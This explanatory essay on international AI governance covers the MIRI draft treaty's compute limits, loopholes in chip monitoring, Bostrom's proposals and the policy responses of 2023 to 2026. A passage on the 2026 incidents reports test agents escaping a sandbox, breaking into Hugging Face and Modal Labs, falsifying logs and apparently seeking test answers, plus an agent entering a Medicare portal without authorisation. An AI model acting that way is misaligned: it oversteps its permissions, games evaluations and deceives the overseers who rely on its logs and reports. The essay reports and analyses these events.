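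Two American chief executives asked the Council for more than their government would support. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify compliance. Such a ban would be easy to sign because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons, but the verification would be new.

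### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its technical governance team has written one of the most detailed designs for a halt to AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents. The team acknowledges that the political will to adopt the agreement is missing and describes many of the numbers in it as best guesses.

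Some proposed AI treaties are meant to limit what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training the model, so these treaties would instead limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Operations used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; listed methods only |
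| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴, for a new model | Banned |

Scher and colleagues describe the upper limit as slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about three times the limit. They estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but a separate, lower limit on further training would prevent them from improving the models much.

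To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the specialised chips are. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

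An executive council with two initial members, the United States and China, would run the agreement and fund its regular budget. Each member could veto any decision of the technical body under the council. This arrangement falls far short of Bostrom's ideal of sharing costs fairly among all people, but is closer to his fallback of whatever system supplies enough protection. Other countries would bear the burden of giving up AI development under rules they had little part in writing.

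### How long the largest unregistered cluster would need

An owner with exactly 16 H100s would not have to register them. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format and about twice as many in an 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses the 8-bit format and keeps the chips busy half the time, so each chip performs about 990 trillion useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take 63 million seconds, or 731 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations.

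The largest unregistered cluster would therefore need two years to reach the banned size for a new model, which agrees with the 730.7 days in the draft's appendix. With the slower number format and the same half-time use, it would need about four years.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
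| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The two-year figure covers only new models. For further training of an existing model, the limit is ten times lower, and the same 16 chips would reach it in 73 days, so inspectors would no longer have a comfortable margin. Many strong models can be downloaded freely, so a developer who wanted to break the agreement would probably start with one. The draft also caps a cluster's memory, which would make it hard to retrain the largest models on 16 chips, but smaller ones would fit.

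The registration dates also conflict. The main text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, but the appendix allows two years for clusters with fewer than 100 chips. Under the two-year deadline, the owner of 99 unregistered chips could complete six banned training runs of 118 days each before having to register. The resulting models would be far smaller than those the leading companies trained before the agreement, so the conflict is more a drafting error than a fatal flaw. Negotiators would still have to settle it, because a state accused of hiding a cluster would cite whichever deadline suited it.

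### What chips reveal and what they hide

For now, inspectors could detect work on the most capable AI models more easily than the nanotechnology Bostrom feared in 2002. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from a few factories to their destinations.

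Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Sixteen of these chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect difficulty with clusters of fewer than 100.

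Chips that left the factories before the agreement are harder to trace. According to the draft's appendix, smugglers have already brought an estimated 100,000 to one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could complete a banned training run in three hours. Such a facility would be easy to see, so an owner who wanted to hide the chips would spread them out.

Developers now get the best results from chips that sit close together with very fast connections between them, but researchers are learning to train one model across distant sites, which is called distributed training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of replacing one site of 100,000 chips with twenty sites of 5,000. Inspectors verifying an international agreement would then have to monitor the smaller sites too.

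Training could also be split among clusters below the registration limit. Twenty-five clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days if linking them didn't slow them down, or in about two months if it halved their speed. At 2025 prices the chips would cost $12.5 million. This would be illegal under the MIRI draft, which counts clusters working on one task as a single cluster, but each site would look legal on its own. Distributed training would also weaken one of the simplest technical checks, connecting registered chips with slow cables so that they can run existing models but not train new ones.

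Better algorithms are the larger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that initially took 16 chips two years to train would take them 244 days after one year, 81 days after two and 27 days after three. To preserve the two-year margin, governments would have to lower the registration limit to five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three, which would mean registering ordinary computers.

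Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which would give inspectors little warning. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven in a single step.

MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as computing. It would ban work on more efficient training methods, distributed training and better AI chips, but allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. This monitoring might be feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but Scher and colleagues admit it would be much less reliable against a few gifted people developing a new method on ordinary computers.

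An AI system could also do some of the research itself. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its authors did not think existing models could do much to help create superintelligence just by running. Once a model could, inspectors would need to know what the permitted chips were being used for. Checking that is harder and much more intrusive than checking whether the chips are training a model.

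As long as powerful AI needs a lot of hardware, monitoring chips reduces the problem of states that refuse to join a treaty. A small state that stayed outside could not easily build such AI if the chip-producing countries refused to supply it. But better algorithms reduce the hardware needed, which makes monitoring less effective and AI more like the technology that Bostrom thought inspectors could not detect. A treaty would therefore be most useful as a way to gain time.

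### Inspections and the use of force

Any member of the MIRI agreement could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year.

The council has to approve each visit by consensus, however, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft's challenge inspections are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Reversing the rule probably makes the draft easier for both powers to accept, but it removes the inspection right in the two countries where it would matter most.

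Washington and Beijing would also each have inspectors stationed at the declared facilities, and both would keep using satellites and spies to check on each other. If one vetoed a visit, the other would treat the refusal as evidence of a violation. It might then leave the agreement or act alone, which a good inspection system should prevent.

Under the draft, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then require extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures fail, members may sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb the facility. They must state their purpose publicly and stop once the danger has passed.

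The draft treaty sets out a written procedure for Bostrom's "last-resort readiness for preemptive action" and would apply it to non-members too. A state could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These withdrawal terms go further than those of existing arms control treaties. The reason for them is North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

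Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate for it. Non-members would not have made this promise, and a member under attack might well break it. The threat of force is credible against a small country with one data centre, but against a nuclear-armed country it risks nuclear war. The agreement could therefore discipline weak holdouts far more easily than strong ones, and the United States and China would have to want it for their own reasons.

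Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full agreement in four stages. In the first, the American and Chinese presidents would issue a joint declaration against certain uses of AI. In the second, the two governments would add secure communication channels and confidential exchanges about advanced systems. They have already begun a few of these steps. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance, and the agreement would take effect only in the fourth.

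### Objections to a strong treaty

Critics worry that an institution strong enough to stop superintelligence would itself be dangerous. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry made a broader version of this argument in *Existential Security* (2023), warning that treating humanity's survival as a security matter can justify extraordinary powers, and that particular states will hold those powers while claiming to act for everyone. The MIRI council fits this description well, because two governments would decide which research the rest of the world may do. A government could also use a register of AI researchers against people it disliked for other reasons.

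Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose limits on the agreement's own powers, including narrow mandates and public explanations for any use of force. The reply is strong if superintelligence is both near and controllable. If it is decades away, the world would have accepted the surveillance for little immediate benefit. If nobody could control it, the case for a treaty would rest on the risk of extinction rather than on a comparison between two kinds of tyranny.

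More people would also die under a halt if better AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei told the Security Council that a molecular mechanism announced by Anthropic might prove useful for gene therapy. Under the MIRI draft, scientists could keep using existing models and train specialised ones for medicine, with permission to exceed the limits where the technical body judged it safe. They would lose whatever more capable general models might have found, and nobody can measure that loss in advance.

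The paper argues that no plausible benefit justifies a 10% chance of extinction, a figure it takes from surveys and public statements by experts. A pause would also postpone most benefits rather than cancel them. But people who die in the meantime would not get them, and a government that put the danger at one in ten thousand could reasonably refuse to pause. The disagreement over a pause is therefore mostly about probabilities, which the UN's scientific panel has not estimated.

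Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer, because by then more people will have more chips, and somebody may train a dangerous model before anyone recognises it. Once that model exists, controlling training is no longer enough. Waiting could make inspection less intrusive, however, if it allowed time to develop better chips with built-in monitoring. Scher and colleagues think these chips are two to five years from being ready and that governments should fund the work now, which would make sense even to someone who rejected the rest of the plan.

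The American government objects to international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, repeated this objection at the Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he wanted each government to develop its own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. Six days later, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no law requires them to keep these promises.

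The case for self-regulation is reasonable. Companies know their systems better than diplomats do, and they can change a procedure in a week, while amending a treaty takes years. The White House can also point out that international organisations give a say to governments with little respect for freedom of speech. The auditors could be useful to a later treaty, because they would already be familiar with the laboratories.

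But the accord does little about competition between countries. A company that slows down at its auditor's request falls behind a foreign rival that has not signed. Neither the Chinese nor the American government has reason to trust an auditor chosen by a company from the other country. If the two governments ever wanted to agree to mutual restraint, each would need to give the other evidence it could check for itself.

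### Bostrom's later proposals

Bostrom returned to governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Nuclear bombs happen to be difficult to build, but nobody knew that in advance.

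In later work, Bostrom argues that the world is vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and the world as a whole cannot reliably stop states from harming each other when that serves their interests. The first problem calls for what he terms preventive policing, and the second for effective global governance. The 2002 paper dealt mostly with the second problem, while the later work gives both equal weight.

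Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video for computers and officials to check. He does not recommend building it at once or claim to have proved that the urn contains a black ball, and he discusses how a despot might abuse the system. But if training keeps getting cheaper, chip monitoring would have to cover more and more computers, which leads towards this kind of surveillance. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would start with data centres and a few thousand researchers. MIRI says surveillance would become morally undesirable, and perhaps impossible, if it had to cover everybody's computer.

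In 2025, Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* considered a much milder arrangement, in which private companies could develop AI as capable as people as long as anyone in the world could buy shares in them. Each company's home government would regulate it for safety and protect foreign shareholders' property. Bostrom compares this with a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory. He finds it more realistic than either if the technology arrives soon, because companies, stock markets and corporate law already exist.

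Shared ownership could ease the race between countries. A government whose citizens and pension funds owned part of a foreign AI company would lose less if that company succeeded, and would have less reason to steal its work or attack it. In 2002 Bostrom worried about the cost of bribing every irresponsible party. Under shared ownership, each party would buy its own stake, so nobody would have to negotiate how much to pay it to sign an agreement.

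The distribution is much less fair than the one Bostrom imagined in 2002. The richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of the world's wealth, so most of the shares would go to people who are already rich unless governments or charities bought some for others. Minority shareholders would also have little say over safety. A share is only worth having if its owner expects to be paid. A rival government might doubt that it would be paid once the company had built something that could overturn the balance of military power, and would then have the same reason as before to build its own.

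## Why new institutions came to AI before other emerging technologies

Governments have created summits, testing institutes and scientific panels for AI, but nothing comparable for molecular nanotechnology, which Bostrom in 2002 thought more likely to cause extinction. States had already cooperated on other extinction-level hazards, through the nuclear and biological treaties decades earlier and the two asteroid groups formed in 2013. But among the emerging technologies Bostrom feared, AI seems to be the first for which governments set up several new international institutions partly because they were worried about a catastrophe.

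### Whether AI really came first

Other new technologies gained international bodies before AI did. In 2006 the OECD set up a working party on manufactured nanomaterials, which coordinates safety testing of tiny particles. In 2014 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity created an expert group on synthetic biology, the design of new or heavily altered organisms. The working party deals with toxicity and the expert group mainly with effects on biodiversity, and governments created neither to prevent a human catastrophe.

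Synthetic biology comes closest to being an exception. The working group on compliance under the Biological Weapons Convention is recent, but it belongs to a much older treaty. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which helps DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, opened in Geneva in 2024, and its founders had catastrophe in mind. However, it is a private organisation and opened after the Bletchley Park summit. If private bodies counted, synthetic biology would have a good case for coming first, because DNA suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen their orders.

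In 2020 AI was not ahead of other emerging technologies in international regulation. Rhodes and Kemp listed catastrophic uses of AI among the gaps in international rules, while biological warfare already had dedicated rules. In the same year Boyd and Wilson urged UN members to act on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, much as they had on nuclear war and near-Earth objects. A good explanation therefore has to include something that changed for AI after 2020 but not for the other three.

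Fifteen founding members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, launched an international body called the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to work on subjects such as responsible use, innovation and the future of jobs. Governments were therefore meeting about AI before most of them talked about extinction. In 2023, some of them began to give the risk of catastrophe as a reason for meeting.

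### Ten weeks in Britain

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one bank's estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. The following March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm. Their concerns included propaganda and unemployment as well as loss of control of civilisation.

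More than 31,000 people eventually signed the open letter, but the companies that would have had to pause their work were largely missing. Newser's *Open Letter Demands AI Labs Pause Sophisticated Work* (2023) cited TechCrunch's finding that nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic was among the early signatories.

The signatories pointed out that society had paused other technologies, including human cloning, changes to inherited human genes and research that makes viruses more dangerous. These are weaker precedents for pausing AI than they seem, because few companies earned money from human cloning and much of the virus research depended on public grants that a government could withhold. AI developers had private investors and a product that millions of people were already using.

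Britain published its own AI policy on 29 March, promising to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. In April it announced its taskforce on advanced AI. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. On 7 June, ten weeks after the policy was published, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

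The best-known warning came between the meeting and the announcement. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the three chief executives signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and professors from Chinese universities. Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. Meta's leaders were not among them. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was not too early to set up institutions for AI and that reducing the risk of extinction would require global action.

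The statement can explain only part of what Britain did, because the taskforce already existed and eight days is a short time in which to conceive and announce an international summit. What the chief executives told Sunak privately on 24 May may have mattered more than the statement they signed on 30 May. One can also exaggerate how far the British government changed its position. The taskforce, the summit and the institute imposed no heavy-handed laws, so all three were compatible with the government's March promise to avoid them.

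Sunak had reasons of his own. He said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, an attractive role for a country that had left the EU and had fewer large AI companies than the United States or China. Some of his advisers also already had an agenda. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce, had argued in an April essay for slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took the possibility of an AI takeover seriously, joined the taskforce's advisory board and later worked for the American institute.

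### Seven explanations and three comparison cases

At least seven explanations fit the events of 2023. Each implies a prediction about other hazards, and three of those hazards are useful comparisons: nanotechnology, which still has no working product of the kind Bostrom feared; mirror life, which scientists warned about early; and asteroids, on which countries cooperate with little rivalry.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison | Result |
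|---|---|---|---|
| The public could use the product | New bodies follow widespread use | Asteroid defence has no consumer product but has two groups | Not necessary for every hazard; fits AI's timing |
| Developers gave warnings | New bodies follow alarm among the people doing the work | Mirror life researchers warned in 2024 and no new intergovernmental body followed | Fails alone |
| A few firms and chip suppliers dominate | New bodies appear where few parties must agree | Few laboratories could attempt mirror life | Fails alone |
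| No treaty already covered it | Uncovered hazards get new bodies | Nanotechnology has neither a treaty nor a body | Fails alone |
| One government wanted to lead and had expert advisers | The first bodies reflect the host's aims | NASA led the asteroid search; no government took up nanotechnology | Fits, but is nearly circular |
| Economic and military stakes were high | Many states join and resist limits | Asteroid groups formed without such stakes | Not necessary for every hazard; fits AI's wide membership |
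| "Safety" meant many things | Support is broad until somebody defines the word | Asteroid defence has one narrow aim | Not necessary for every hazard; hard to test for AI |

Mirror life is the strongest evidence against the view that AI got new institutions because its developers warned about it. Some of the scientists who asked everyone to stop had worked towards mirror cells, whereas the AI chief executives called their technology a possible cause of extinction and kept building it. If sincerity or sacrifice were enough to produce a new institution, mirror life would have one by now. One could reply that governments had more time to deal with mirror bacteria, or that the scientists' restraint made a new body seem unnecessary.

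Warnings have worked when the people who received them funded the research. In 1974 leading geneticists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They discussed safety rules at Asilomar in California the following year, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grant. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that accepts their warnings can't enforce safety rules in the same way by threatening to withdraw grants.

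The small number of leading AI companies made the new institutions easier to arrange, because Sunak could bring most of the important developers to one summit, but it does not explain why he wanted to. The lack of a treaty also affects the form of an institution more than the decision to create one. Diplomats worried about engineered pathogens can add a working group to the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas those worried about AI had to start something new. Nanotechnology had no treaty to build on either, and nobody created a new institution for it.

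AI's own history is a better comparison than other hazards. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar AI Principles, which called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI supported them. By then developers had warned about AI, a small group of laboratories led the field, no treaty covered it, and the idea of AI safety was broad. The first AI safety summit and testing institute still took another six years, so those four conditions were not enough to produce them.

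By 2023 the public had a chatbot to use, investors expected enormous profits, the British government wanted to lead, and the models had become much more capable. All this changed within a few months, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The chatbot's success attracted investment, which raised the stakes and made leadership more attractive to the prime minister.

ChatGPT probably mattered because it showed people what a risky technology could do, which other popular products of such technologies had not. Diabetics have used insulin from genetically modified bacteria since 1982, but injecting it does not show anyone what an engineered pathogen could do. A person who asks a chatbot to write a computer program sees a modest version of the ability that worries experts. By May 2023, according to a poll the Center for AI Safety cited, 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's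 future. Without a comparable poll from before ChatGPT, this is only weak evidence that ChatGPT changed their minds.

Britain's influence is clearer in the purpose of the new institutions than in their existence. Governments would almost certainly have created some without Sunak. The G7, a group of rich democracies, began its own talks on AI rules in May 2023, and in July the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies. But without him, governments might have paid less attention to catastrophe, since the summit declarations stopped addressing it once France and India became hosts. A willing government is not enough by itself, however. Finland funded proposals on existential risk in 2017, but they didn't lead to an institution for years.

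The "safety" label let people with different fears support the same institution. A campaigner against biased hiring software and a researcher worried about extinction could both welcome an AI safety institute in 2023. Such a coalition was predicted to split once officials defined the institute's purpose, and in Britain it did when Kyle removed bias from the institute's work in 2025. But the institute kept its staff and budget after the split, so the broad label was necessary only at the start, if at all.

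Seven conditions that can each be present or absent give 128 possible combinations, so with only four hazards to compare, many explanations fit. The most plausible is that a popular product and large profits made governments pay attention to AI, the absence of a treaty led them to create new bodies, and Britain and its advisers put catastrophic risks on the agenda. Another emerging technology with a popular product, large profits and no treaty would test this explanation, particularly if no government tried to lead.

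### The incidents of 2026

Most of the institutions existed before AI agents did serious damage outside a laboratory, so the incidents of 2026 cannot be why they were created, though those incidents may explain what governments did next.

| 2026 | Incident or warning | Government step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic discloses Mythos Preview's hacking ability | None yet |
| May | None | Washington explores an emergency channel with Beijing |
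| June | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal, unknown to Australia | The United States suspends two Anthropic models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' attack on Hugging Face | None yet |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish a letter | None yet |
| September | OpenAI tells Australia about the June breach | Australia orders a review; the United States and China agree on an incident channel |
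| 10 November | None | Australia announces a regulator |

Anthropic's announcement on 7 April was about a model's ability rather than an accident. Mythos Preview had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In May the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led American officials to explore an emergency channel with China before Trump's visit there. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier talks but had found little interest until those few weeks.

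The American government then restricted new models before any agent had attacked Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers because officials thought it had similar abilities. These restrictions were among the strongest government actions of the year, and both responded to what the models could do.

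In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, could carry out cyberattacks inside a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. A Reuters report relayed by VOA said that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Axios reported that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

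Nolan says the agents were trying to steal the test answers. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents attacked a real company for a test result, without anyone telling them to.

The Australian breach was smaller and happened earlier. In June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's health insurance programme. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company told the government in September. Its chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare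 portal breach*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor but the breach unacceptable. On 10 November he announced a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation, keep their systems secure throughout development and quickly report incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one of them suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

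This is the clearest case of an incident leading to policy, because Albanese ordered the review in response to the breach and based his plan on it. But the review asked ministers only to consider mandatory reporting and possible criminal offences, and parliament has yet to see a bill. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had already reported in September that new AI laws were expected from 2027, so the breach may only have added duties to a law that was already planned.

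The attack on Hugging Face is less likely to have caused the channel between Washington and Beijing, because it came two months after officials had begun exploring an agreement, though two months before the presidents reached one. It probably influenced what people expected the channel to cover. The Straits Times notes that out-of-control agents became prominent after OpenAI's disclosures, and the trigger Triolo suggested was a break-in of that kind. Without the later attacks, the two governments might still have agreed to talk after Mythos arrived, though perhaps more about hackers using AI than about AI acting on its own.

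The timing also shows why reporting rules matter. The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but Australia could not react to it until September. If OpenAI had detected and disclosed the breach in June, governments would have been warned about agents several weeks before a much larger attack.

### What the employees asked for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow progress across the industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The version thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* had 1,224 signatures, and the one Willison (2026) quoted a few days later had 1,324.

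Staff at the leading companies had not signed in March 2023, and Meta's leaders had not signed in May 2023. In July 2026 Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The request was also milder than the one in March 2023. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

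The letter's main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. On 4 June, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and had called for a coordinated way to pause. The attack on Hugging Face therefore made the letter more urgent but did not supply its main argument.

The American government has not granted the request. Two months later Trump agreed to the dialogue with China and signed an accord under which companies police themselves. Neither creates tools for verifying a slowdown in both countries.

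### Why the commitments stayed voluntary

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slows down alone could lose to the others, but this may be too pessimistic. Suppose that two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race at 1, and that a company gets 0 if it slows down alone. If racing while the other slows down is worth 4, each company will race whatever the other does. If it is worth only 2, because the extra risk outweighs the extra profit, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does too.

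If the value is 2, the companies mainly need reliable evidence about each other, which better verification tools would provide. If it is 4, they also need penalties that make racing less attractive. The employees' signatures suggest many of them would choose 2. The companies' shareholders might not, nor might a government that expects the winner of the race to gain a lasting military advantage.

The money and military power that brought states to the summits also made them reluctant to accept limits. Axios links roughly 40% of the American stock market to AI and a record third of American wealth to the same shares. A slowdown would reduce voters' savings long before it visibly prevented a disaster. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers showed little support for formal talks with China because they saw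 AI as a winner-take-all race.

At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. Sullivan thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubted that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. The article raises the possibility that Beijing could use its position behind the United States to obtain concessions. Bostrom feared this kind of bargaining, but China is far too powerful for the other states to leave out.

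The small number of firms and chip suppliers might make a treaty work, but nobody has signed one. Chips are a further obstacle because the narrow supply that would make a strict agreement easier to check also lets the United States hold China back. China is unlikely to accept chip monitoring by the country that denies it chips.

Governments have been willing to impose legal requirements on AI developers at home. The American administration, which rejects global governance, made Anthropic withdraw two models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Australia plans to add its own rules. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that reporting breaches by their agents was currently voluntary, and said they would welcome a requirement to do so. Binding rules have advanced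 further inside countries than between them, perhaps because a national law doesn't require a government to trust its rivals.

The asteroid groups are also voluntary, so rivalry is not the only reason for voluntary arrangements. But relying on voluntary cooperation is a much more serious weakness for AI, because a company or government can gain from hiding a dangerous model. An astronomer has little reason to hide an asteroid, and a country gains nothing by letting one hit.

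### Whether talk of extinction served the companies

When the chief executives signed the statement in May 2023, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product might end humanity also implies that the product is very powerful. Critics also suspected that the executives wanted regulation that would keep out competitors. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a new one. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying in a way that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

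The suspicion is reasonable. Elon Musk signed the March letter while setting up xAI, which would have had six months to catch up if its rivals had paused. DW reported that Musk was the main funder of the letter's organiser, according to the EU's transparency register. In 2026 Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. But LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it was giving away its models and strict licensing would have threatened that strategy.

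Self-interest does not explain all the signatures. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and the signatories of the May statement included specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology who had no AI product to sell. If the companies wanted licences to protect them from competition, the summits did not provide any, but they did give the companies early influence over institutions that depend on their cooperation. A company also has a motive to exaggerate a real danger, so its motives cannot settle how large the danger is, though independent tests can help to.

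Another criticism is that the focus on extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The March letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that regulators should concentrate on the companies deploying these systems and on exploited workers, not on imagined powerful minds. Before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained to Sunak that he had neglected the people most affected by AI.

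The Center for AI Safety had called it crucial to deal with present harms as well, and the March signatories had mentioned propaganda and unemployment before loss of control. The Center's press release does not show where a government will spend its money, but there is some experimental evidence on public attention. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

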